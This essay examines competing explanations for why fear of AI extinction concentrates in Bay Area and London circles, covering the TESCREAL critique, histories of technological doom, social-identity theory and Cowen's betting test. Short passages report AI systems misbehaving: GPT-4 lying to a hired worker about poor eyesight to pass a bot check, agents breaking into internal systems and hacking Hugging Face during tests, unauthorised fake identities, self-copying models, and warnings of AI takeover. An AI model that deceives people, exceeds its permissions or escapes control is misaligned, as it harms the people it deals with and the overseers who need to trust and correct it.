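Some members care a great deal about IQ. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article by the philosopher Émile Torres, repeats a former effective altruist's report that leaders had tested a system for scoring members. Members with an IQ below 120 would lose points, and those who worked on AI safety would gain them.

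But the argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on intelligence being a single number. An AI would be dangerous if it were better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering, whether or not those skills had a common source. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence was an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills separately. Benzon's criticism is strongest against people who treat a rising test score as a measure of power without showing that AI would have such skills. Like the other explanations, it doesn't explain well where the movement settled, because parents in Seoul and Singapore take test scores at least as seriously as anyone in Berkeley, and neither city became one of the movement's main hubs.

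### TESCREAL

The most ambitious cultural theory comes from Timnit Gebru and Torres. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven "isms": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is a version of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of mind through the universe. Longtermism is the view that our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

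Truthdig describes these seven groups as a single movement that has grown since the 1980s and whose parts have merged. Some people, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, appear in several of them. According to Torres, all seven look forward to a technological paradise in which people live for ever, settle other galaxies and multiply into the trillions. They see superintelligence as the quickest way there. As it came to seem closer, some believers, the "doomers", began to worry that it would destroy humanity and the paradise with it. Others, accelerationists such as Andreessen, thought this very unlikely and wanted to go faster. On this theory, both sides belong to the same movement and want the same future.

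Gebru and Torres trace the family back further. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley was both an early transhumanist and president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that prejudices from that tradition remain widespread among people building AI. This is a serious charge about the builders' values, but Huxley's views in the 1950s aren't evidence of whether a system built in the 2020s will be safe.

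Torres defines "TESCREAList" inconsistently. Early in the article, it means someone who "endorses most or all" of the seven ideologies, but later it means anyone "linked to more than one". A person who reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity would count under the second definition but almost certainly not under the first. Globaia is more careful in its digest of Gebru and Torres' 2024 paper, noting that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know they are close to them.

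In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan criticizes the label but accepts part of the idea. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and Torres is a former longtermist who came to see longtermism as harmful, so neither writer is neutral. Brennan agrees that people such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions they rarely notice: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. In the same way, a medieval peasant visiting modern America would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as elections and equal laws.

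Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer shared beliefs from shared assumptions. Many effective altruists accept the argument about AI but reject transhumanism. Some work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Brennan also disputes Torres' claim that longtermists fear extinction chiefly because it would prevent trillions of future lives. People who worry about AI generally expect extinction well before 2100, and someone who thinks a machine may kill everyone within thirty years has an ordinary reason to be afraid, whether or not they care about lives in the distant future.

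I think this is Brennan's best point, but Torres' own examples show another weakness in the theory. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share a worldview, it may explain why they both think AI matters more than almost anything else, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky expects AI to kill us and Andreessen expects it to cure disease.

In the abstract of their paper, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety, and ask why anyone treats building it as an unquestioned goal. Yudkowsky could agree with this. Two of the movement's fiercest critics have therefore reached one of its main conclusions through different reasoning.

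In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book on the beliefs of Silicon Valley, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) says that a "monocultural community" centred on the Bay Area developed its hopes and fears long before anyone built today's models. The novelist Vernor Vinge was writing about the Singularity in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil developed the idea further in the 2000s. This supports the claim that working on modern AI isn't what first made people afraid. Farrell adds that these visions may have helped to produce the technology, much as Max Weber thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation had helped to produce capitalism. However, the order of events doesn't show that the fear is a fantasy, because a good forecaster would also think of a danger before the machine exists.

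### A century of technological apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who blames the movement for helping to start the AI companies, has also written a history of the fear that technology will end civilisation. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), he asks when ordinary people began to believe this. He excludes Christian millenarian movements because they expected Christ, not a machine, to transform the world.

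He finds nothing of the kind in the Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin saw early balloons, realised that air power would change war, and hoped it might convince kings that fighting was foolish. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial society would collapse, but the public took little notice.

Landau-Taylor says the fear became popular only after the First World War. People who had believed in steady progress saw trucks and machine guns used for slaughter and reasonably assumed that weapons would become deadlier. In a parliamentary debate in 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air power. Clement Attlee said much the same and wanted to put civil aviation under international control. Politicians who shared the fear supported the League of Nations and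 limits on warships.

After 1945 people attached the fear to particular technologies. They expected nuclear bombs to poison the whole planet with fallout and, from the 1980s, to cause a "nuclear winter" by filling the upper atmosphere with soot. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added that raw materials would run out and pollution would grow out of control. Global warming became the next fear in the late 1980s, followed by AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

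Landau-Taylor says much the same thing happened each time. Intellectuals described a danger that would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Some then vividly described it happening within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists dropped the qualifications. When nothing had happened after twenty or thirty years, most people lost interest without deciding that the argument was wrong.

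Some of his cases support him well. The famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen on the scale he described, and metals and fuels are more plentiful now than in 1972. Acting on the false alarm also did harm. Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist who had met European researchers influenced by *The Limits to Growth*, made population forecasts that helped justify the one-child policy.

Pollution is different because factories fitted scrubbers largely to comply with the law. Landau-Taylor says that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve the problem, but mentions a few lines later that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements. The ozone layer is an even clearer example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, and the layer is now recovering.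 Landau-Taylor lists the replacement of those chemicals among industry's successes, but it happened because people believed Molina and Rowland's warning.

Nuclear war is harder to judge. He has reasonable doubts about nuclear winter, because smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 didn't rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. But most people who feared nuclear war thought it would be terrible if it happened, and it hasn't happened. The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, after decades of treaties and campaigning. Nobody can say how much the fear contributed to this, but a war that people worked hard to prevent doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions.

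The fear of bombers in the 1930s is a difficult case for every side of the argument. Baldwin expected aircraft to destroy cities and civilisation with them. The campaign for disarmament failed and aircraft did destroy cities in the war that followed, but civilisation survived and Europe recovered.

A history like this is also biased, because nobody could survive to write one that included a correct prediction of extinction. Even if we ignore that, the record is too short to justify much confidence. Landau-Taylor describes about seven earlier fears. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures, or 1/9 (11%) after seven. That is close to the p(doom) that many AI researchers in the movement report. The rule starts from even odds and treats all cases alike, so the figure itself isn't worth much, but it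 shows that seven false alarms are a poor reason to ignore an eighth warning. Landau-Taylor might agree, since he says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits and asks only that people demand a complete argument.

His explanation of why some fears never caught on is weaker. He suggests that engineered pandemics and self-copying nanomachines fit less neatly into a story of industry destroying itself through pride, or that the fears about them lacked good activists. But a laboratory that builds a plague would fit that story well.

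### Why a Western fear would gather in three cities

A culture shared by the whole West can't explain why worry about AI extinction clusters in a few Western cities. If Christianity prepared people to fear machines, the worry should be as strong in Madrid and Dallas as in Berkeley. If the memory of slavery did, the worry should be strong in Brazil, which imported more enslaved Africans than any other country, and in France, which lost its richest colony to a slave revolution. None of these places except Berkeley is a centre of the AI-risk movement.

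Landau-Taylor's history has a similar problem. The earlier fears he describes drew huge crowds from many places. About a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, whereas PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300. If the movement were just the newest product of a general appetite for apocalypse, it should look more like the campaign against the bomb, with branches in ordinary towns and few paid experts.

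TESCREAL and the counterculture explain the locations better, because they concern networks of people who lived in particular places. But the TESCREAL theory relies on facts that the history of the founders already covers, such as who was on the Extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom found a job and where Yudkowsky found donors. It does add a reason why those people thought AI was important.

A shared culture may still explain why people listened once the founders began to make the argument. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily picture a machine that turns on its makers. This would apply equally in Oxford, Oslo or Kansas City, and it fits the survey evidence that millions of people far from any hub think AI could end humanity.

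### Extreme risk in China and Japan

Chinese and Japanese researchers show a good deal of interest in the fear of AI extinction, which would be surprising if the fear depended on Western religion or history. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia gave extinction a somewhat higher probability than average.

In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Later that year, Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and other researchers reported that two AI models had copied themselves without human help. Pan also sat on the committee of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a meeting on the risks of artificial general intelligence previously held in cities including San Francisco, London and Singapore.

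The long official list of risks suggests that people in China can take the idea seriously without a Judeo-Christian upbringing. It doesn't prove that its writers worry about each risk, and it isn't evidence that the idea arose separately in China, because Chinese researchers read the same English-language papers as everyone else.

Japan's government mostly uses milder terms. NICT's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a January meeting about "safety, security, and trustworthiness", terms broad enough to include biased hiring software as well as extinction. The Cabinet Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute hosted the meeting.

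Researchers in Japan have gone further, partly with foreign encouragement. In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI company, and Araya, a Japanese one, held the country's first conference on AI alignment. The idea seems to have come directly from the existing hubs. According to the *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the companies wanted to "generate excitement" about alignment among Japanese researchers. The announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, promised about 50 guests from organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and the University of Tokyo, and a conversation with Jaan Tallinn.

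Visitors found it hard to promote AI safety in Japan. A contributor to *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* called the country "a tough nut to crack" and recommended practical talk about safety over abstract argument. Interest did grow, but AI Safety Tokyo, a local group, says in a funding appeal on Manifund that it can't take full credit, because the sudden success of large language models had made safety a priority everywhere. Japanese culture was the same before and after ChatGPT, while interest in safety grew as the technology advanced. This counts against the claim that building AI has nothing to do with the fear.

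The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, grew out of that first conference. Slides by its chair, Takahashi (2024), list members from the research institute RIKEN, Keio University and the University of Tokyo. Kadoi, a Japanese commenter on LessWrong, wrote that ALIGN's members discuss alignment from many angles, including existential risk.

ALIGN's language partly resembles what Ito described. In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network (2026) announced a group on "intelligence symbiosis", which continues earlier Japanese work on how people might coexist with machines after the Singularity. Its chair, Hiroshi Yamakawa, and his colleagues want to study "AI immune systems" and ethics that machines might develop for themselves. A Berkeley researcher would more likely ask how to control such a machine. Culture may therefore have less effect on whether people see a danger than on what they propose to do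 about it.

Lack of money has been a more practical obstacle. According to the *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Japan had about 80 events on AI safety in a year, but volunteers run most of the groups, and many of these volunteers would like to do the work full time. An annual international conference on technical AI safety began in Tokyo, but its organisers moved it to Oxford in 2026 because Tokyo had no "funded ecosystem to keep it".

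## The claim that professing the belief marks membership

Friends may have persuaded people that AI may kill everyone, if a shared culture and shared donors did not. William Benzon, the blogger who used Japan's robots to argue that building machines needn't cause fear, holds that people accept AI doom because doing so admits them to a group, not because the arguments are strong. On this account the belief is a shibboleth. In the biblical story behind the word, soldiers guarding a river crossing made each traveller say "shibboleth" and killed those who pronounced it as the enemy did. The word meant an ear of grain, or possibly a stream, but the soldiers were testing only pronunciation.

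### Benzon's argument step by step

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how a superintelligent machine would work, so nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance that it would kill us.
2. The arguments for extinction are therefore too weak to explain why so many clever people accept it.
3. People who accept it gain friends, colleagues and respect in a community they value.
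4. People tend to take on the beliefs that such a community rewards.
5. Members of the movement therefore believe mainly because they want to belong.

Benzon's thesis depends mostly on the claim that the arguments for fearing extinction from AI are weak. If they were strong, clever people would accept them anyway, and friendship would explain little. Anyone who uses the thesis to dismiss the fear has therefore assumed the main point in dispute. Ignorance about how superintelligence would work also supports a p(doom) of 0.1% no better than one of 20%.

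Benzon complained about this ignorance in New Savanna's *Rogue AI & the relationship between reality and community orientations* (2022), almost three months before ChatGPT came out. He was fair to say then that much of the discussion relied on something like magic. Researchers have since had real systems to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, testers watched it hire a worker online to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and tell the worker that it had poor eyesight. Nobody can calculate p(doom) from that, but people can assess it as evidence about machines without joining a group.

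The same post distinguishes between a group's "reality orientation" and its "community orientation", which roughly mean attention to the problem the group exists to deal with and attention to the group's own life. Benzon admits that these are little more than names so far. He thinks the community should serve the work on the problem, and that in the AI-risk movement this reversed at about the time Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He suggests that since then the danger has mostly given members a reason to keep up their elaborate discussions. He is even tempted to say that they became a community only when AI risk had their attention and they "closed ranks".

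The history partly fits this claim. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, first visited San Francisco in 2008. The person who met her at the airport tried to convince her that AI was the direst threat facing humanity, and she ended up in a shared house in Santa Clara with more than a dozen people from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. So a community formed around the danger, but years before 2014. Machine learning also advanced quickly around 2014 and 2015, which gave people a reason to think more about AI whether or not they cared about the community. And Bostrom's book brought in outsiders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, which would be odd if the group were closing itself off.

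Benzon also tells a parable of two clubhouses, in which a shared threat holds a group together better than a shared hope. This is plausible, because people who hope for the same thing can wait for it separately, whereas a threat gives them something to do together and a reason to resent anyone who won't help. Yudkowsky's institute allows a rough comparison. He started it hoping to build a friendly AI, and most of its growth came after he had become afraid. But AI had also improved a great deal by then, so the growth may have had little to do with fear holding the group together.

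### Social identity and strange beliefs

Social psychologists have studied why people take on the beliefs of their groups. In the early 1970s Henri Tajfel and his colleagues put schoolboys into groups at random and asked each boy, in private, to divide money among the others. The boys tended to favour their own group, though they hadn't met or dealt with anyone in it. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, Tajfel cared more about the finding that boys would accept less money for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other one.

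Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, developed this work into social identity theory. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from belonging to groups, along with the feelings they attach to belonging. People want to think well of themselves, so they look for ways their group compares favourably with others. *Authority matters* adds that they feel pride when they conform to their group's norms and beliefs, and embarrassment or shame when they don't. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* summarises the sociologist Francesca Cancian's view that people needn't have absorbed those norms deeply, because it is enough to know which actions and attributes other members respect.

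This theory predicts that rationalists will report a higher p(doom) when thinking of themselves as rationalists than when thinking of themselves as, for example, parents. An experimenter could test this by asking half of a sample of rationalists about their friends in the movement before asking for their p(doom), and the other half afterwards.

But Tajfel's experiments differ greatly from this case. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that the boys had no information about the recipients' merit or need, and that participants in such studies may do what they think the experimenter wants. People deciding whether to fear AI have plenty of information besides group membership. The boys were also dividing money, so the results don't show that they would have changed their minds about a matter of fact.

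The experiments also don't explain why a group would choose a strange belief as its sign of membership. One likely reason is that strange beliefs are more informative. If 80% of a group's members say something and only 2% of other people do, hearing a stranger say it multiplies the odds that they are a member by 40. Hearing "AI will change the world" would barely change the odds, because nearly everyone says it. A strange belief also exposes people to ridicule, which puts off those who come to meetings only for perks such as free food.

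If professing the belief marks membership, it should become a less useful marker as the belief spreads. About 9% of British adults already named AI as a likely cause of extinction before Jacob Coxon's resignation made the news. Members who wanted to recognise one another would by now need something subtler, such as a technical vocabulary or a position in one of the movement's internal disputes.

### What visitors to the Bay Area saw

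Over the winter of 2023–24, a magazine reporter attended several of Grace's dinner parties in West Berkeley and a meal at a shared house nearby. Friendship, work and housing overlapped almost completely. Grace had founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, then her boyfriend, and two of their six housemates were among its first employees. Other friends lived in houses with names like the Outpost and the Bailey, which was named after a fallacy that rationalists dislike. Residents of the shared house planned their food shopping and their children's homeschooling together online.

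At gatherings like Grace's, people often started a conversation by asking "What are your timelines?" (meaning when they expected AI to reach various abilities) or "What's your p(doom)?" Guests could give almost any answer, even though the questions sound like tests of membership. One said "well above eighty per cent", Grace said between 10% and 90%, and the rest were reluctant to commit. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether intelligence was dangerous in itself. Grace remarked that mice seem to be doing fine despite elephants. To fit in, a guest apparently had to understand the question and enjoy arguing about it, but didn't have to believe in doom.

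The reporter's evidence is limited because Grace chose the guests and they knew a journalist was listening. Anyone who was no longer invited because of their doubts would not have been there to say so. But Grace's account of why she started AI Impacts also does not fit Benzon's distinction well. She said everyone she knew seemed worried, so she thought they could use more clarity about whether to be. Her friends' opinions led her to the question, and she then studied it.

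The greeting soon spread beyond insiders. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked every participant at a forum in Washington for their p(doom).

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", has collected more recent material at parties and conferences, and in off-the-record interviews of about an hour each with researchers at the leading AI companies, both friends and strangers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, she said that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that founders gain more admiration by promising to automate all human labour. Sun thinks the insult puts impressionable young people off working on safety, although technical safety research has suffered less, partly because of Geoffrey Hinton's prestige. Her sources are anonymous, so nobody else can check how common these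 attitudes are.

If Sun is right, a newcomer to San Francisco who wanted to be accepted would do better to join the other side. Defenders of Benzon's thesis could reply that a belief can earn respect inside a group and scorn outside it. Tajfel and Turner argued that members of a low-status group sometimes decide that the trait others despise is a virtue, and many people in the movement cheerfully call themselves "weirdos". That helps explain why people stay after others have mocked them, but it explains less well why they would join in the first place, when they could join more admired groups in the same city.

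### The tribes of AI opinion

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, studied how people sort themselves and others into camps. They drew on research papers, open letters, news coverage and social media posts, so they describe public arguments and not private life. They discuss a March 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Other researchers working on the dangers of AI criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks while companies were already doing harm.

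Bristow and colleagues describe stereotypes of the safety and ethics camps, which they call Alignment and Ethics. In the stereotypes, Alignment sees a technical problem and believes the excitement about AI is justified, while Ethics sees social problems and thinks the excitement is hype. They argue that both stereotypes are inaccurate. Both camps distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules, and many people fit in neither camp.

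They worry about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions become correlated. Whether AI could escape human control, whether hiring software is biased and whether effective altruists are elitist are logically unrelated questions. If someone's answers always match one side's, that person has probably taken some of them from friends. Such evidence could support Benzon better than shared houses do, because it concerns what people believe rather than whom they live with. But it would apply to both sides, and Bristow and colleagues found that many real opinions don't fit this pattern so neatly.

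There are also more camps now. Sun has met a few influential people in AI who don't much mind whether humans stay in control. One told her he was more worried about "the monkeys", meaning people, still running things. She doesn't think this view is common at the companies.

### Cowen's test

Members who professed the belief only to show that they belonged could ignore it when managing their money. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, suspects that many of them do. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) announced an interview in which he asked the worriers for a more convincing case. He has since pressed them to bet against the stock market, reasoning that shares should fall as catastrophe approaches.

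One way to do this is to buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. They pay well if prices collapse and usually expire worthless if they don't. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall, and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments. He concludes that people who refuse may sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

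His fullest statement of the test, Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), lists ten replies that he considers mistaken, including "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" He finds it telling that effective altruists readily learn the details of mosquito nets or asteroids but have not learned enough finance to make the bet. He names the writer Aella as one pessimist who he believes has in effect made it.

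Some worriers told Cowen that the end of the world would come without warning, so market prices would never fall in advance. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he replies that they are then predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will ever persuade more investors. His reply is clever but not quite right, because an investor could accept the whole argument and still keep shares in AI companies. A company that may help to end the world in ten years could pay excellent dividends until then.

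Many worriers expect a boom. The writer Tom Chivers told Cowen that AI would most likely enrich the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that everyone would die. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy stocks such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole market rises fast. As an investor, he says, the opposite of a worrier is someone who thinks AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

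A recent bet supports him. In August 2026 Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), don't mention extinction, but MacAskill bet $10,000 on a forecast that would pay him while he was still alive to use the money.

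### What a 20% p(doom) would justify

Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague, thinks believers should borrow as much as they can and enjoy their last years. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she borrows $50,000 at 8% interest and repays it all after ten years, she will owe about $108,000. She sees only an 80% chance of being alive to pay, so her expected repayment is about $86,000. That is what she would owe at 5.6% interest if she were certain to survive, so her belief effectively lowers her interest rate by 2.4 percentage points. Few people would take on a huge debt for holidays because of a rate cut that size.

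Each extra bit of spending also brings less enjoyment than the last. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about taking on debt in *AI*, a post of practical advice for worried readers. He adds that even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave enough time for borrowers to face the costs.

The value of puts depends more on how the catastrophe would unfold. Suppose Anna spends $5,000 a year on puts that pay $100,000 in a crash. Because sellers charge a margin, ordinary crashes return only $4,000 a year on average. The possibility of an AI catastrophe adds to her expected return only if the market would crash first and leave her time to collect. If that happens in a quarter of the catastrophes she imagines, the extra payout is worth about $550 a year, and she still loses $450 on average. She would break even if it happened in about 45% of them.

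People often buy insurance even though they lose money on average, because the payout comes when they need it most. Anna's payout would come when she might have only months to live. Cowen suggests that she could send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering, which would be a good use of it, but she could also give the $5,000 to a charity now. Her decision whether to buy puts depends as much on how she expects investors to behave as on her p(doom).

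The test is fairer to people who are nearly certain. Caplan (2017) made it possible to bet on extinction by having the optimist pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring what either could earn by investing the money, this favours anyone whose p(doom) for the period is above 50%, so Anna should turn it down. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else accepted the offer for nine years, until Greg Colbourn took $250 on the same terms. Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively.

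Some cases do look bad for the believers. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer scientist who told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of extinction in about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the scientist avoided the question. The physicist Michael Nielsen met a senior person at an AI start-up who put p(doom) at 50%. Nielsen asked how anyone could go on building the technology, and the person replied that "in the meantime" there was a nice house and car.

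The same essay offers a defence that Caplan and Cowen don't address. Even people with a fatal diagnosis change their ordinary spending surprisingly little, and nobody concludes that they don't believe their doctors. The essay attributes this mostly to social norms. Everyone knows how a person with a normal future is supposed to handle money, and somebody who cashed in their pension to build a bunker would find it harder to persuade a minister to regulate AI. This defence partly supports Benzon, since it concedes that these people care a lot about what others think of them, although here the others are outside the movement.

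### What members have given up

Savings are a narrow measure of sincerity. Christiano and Dan Hendrycks both turned down lucrative jobs to work on AI safety. Hendrycks, who started a safety nonprofit, asked what the point of making money was "if we blow up the world". Some people in Grace's circle gave away their savings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Other members have given up little for the belief or even profited from it, since a researcher can earn several hundred thousand dollars a year working on alignment at Anthropic.

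These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them meant what they said. They are weaker evidence against Benzon's claim, because groups often admire members who give something up, and a person can sincerely hold a belief first picked up from friends. Colbourn, for example, had mixed motives. In 2024 he accepted a much larger bet, in which another effective altruist gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn must pay back twice that, adjusted for inflation, if he is alive at the end of 2027. He said a major motive was to signal how serious he was. But he was trying to impress people who dismissed the danger, and said he would rather have bet against an accelerationist.

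### Accelerationists and sceptics have badges too

Social identity theory describes the accelerationists at least as well as it does the AI-risk movement. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google researcher who posts as Based Beff Jezos, has said that his friends in technology were depressed because society told them they were bad. He wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes", which is almost exactly what Tajfel and Turner would expect a group under criticism to want. His followers put a fast-forward symbol beside their names online, while people who want to slow AI down use a pause or stop symbol. The investor Marc Andreessen added "p(Doom) = 0" to his profile. When Benjamin Hampikian, an early member, mocked the group's joke about a "thermodynamic God", Verdon blocked him, which is a clearer case of a group punishing dissent than anything the reporter saw at Grace's dinners.

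The accelerationists also complicate the parable of the clubhouses. They gather around a hope, yet their party in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023 drew 300 people, about as many as PauseAI's largest protest, although a party is easier to enjoy than a protest. They also see a threat in the people they accuse of wanting to stop progress, so Benzon could claim them as an example.

Critics who think talk of extinction is hype also have colleagues and catchphrases. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that some of them dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect", a phrase that shows which side its user is on about as reliably as "p(doom)" does. Even Cowen's test appeals most to a particular group, economists who blog, among whom a good record of public bets earns respect. Yudkowsky was impressed by Caplan's betting record.

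If belonging to a group discredits the fear of AI, it discredits Verdon's confidence and the critics' scorn just as much. An outsider would then have to either ignore everybody or go back to the arguments.

### What the thesis would have to show

To explain this movement in particular, Benzon would first need to explain why AI became the badge. People in Grace's circle also had stranger ideas. Some signed up to have their bodies frozen after death, and a few deliberately infected themselves with genetically engineered bacteria that are supposed to prevent tooth decay. Freezing should make a good badge because it is expensive and outsiders find it bizarre, but it produced no comparable movement. Benzon could answer that AI is a threat, whereas freezing offers hope, but engineered pandemics are also a threat, and many effective altruists work on them without being called a tribe for it.

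He would also need evidence that the group accepts people who profess the belief and excludes those who doubt it. Someone could post pairs of equally careful essays on LessWrong from unknown accounts, one arguing for a high p(doom) and the other for a low one, and compare the votes and replies. His claim about 2014 can also be tested, because the forum's archives are public. A researcher could count how many posts each year made checkable claims about AI and how many were about the community itself, then do the same for a group that nobody suspects of closing ranks.

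The claim also has trouble explaining believers who never joined the movement. Hinton didn't need friends in it, and neither do the millions of British adults who think AI could end humanity. At most, the claim applies to people who had something to gain from belonging. Even for them, it matters whether their p(doom) rose after they made friends in the movement or was already high when they arrived.

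## The members' own explanation, and the evidence on what comes first

Members of the movement usually give a simpler explanation for their fear, which is that they looked at what AI systems could do, or at the arguments about where the systems were heading, and found them frightening. On this account, the worry is most common among people who build the most capable systems, see results before the public does, or met the arguments early. Most of those people work in or near San Francisco and London, so the worry is concentrated there. Similarly, doctors in Wuhan were more alarmed about the new coronavirus in January 2020 than doctors elsewhere, and people did not attribute this to their friendships.

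### The warnings of 2026

An AI company works with a new model for some time before customers can use it, and some models are never released. If unreleased models behave alarmingly, the company's staff should become afraid before other people do.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that one researcher was leaving Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and that another had left OpenAI over ethical concerns. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). That summer the companies admitted to a series of accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems during tests and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models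 during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. A person familiar with the companies told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a wider change in how the companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Much of what he posted concerned his colleagues' beliefs rather than a discovery of his own. He wrote that executives who sound measured in the press had told him in private that they were afraid. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed. Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

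Critics answer that frightening talk raises the companies' valuations and invites rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Coxon is a poor example of this. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but publicly warning that AI may kill everyone is an unlikely way to support their price.

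A better objection is that these people didn't come to the models with open minds. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, a job that attracts people who are already worried, and worried people founded Anthropic. Marks' remark about seniority has the same weakness. Senior staff may be more afraid because they see more, or because they joined when the company was small and drew most of its recruits from the movement. Coxon described some of the mood inside as "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and he thought this paranoia could help to justify pressing ahead.

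### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

On 9 November Paul Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, introduced by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly even. Forbes Australia reported that Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

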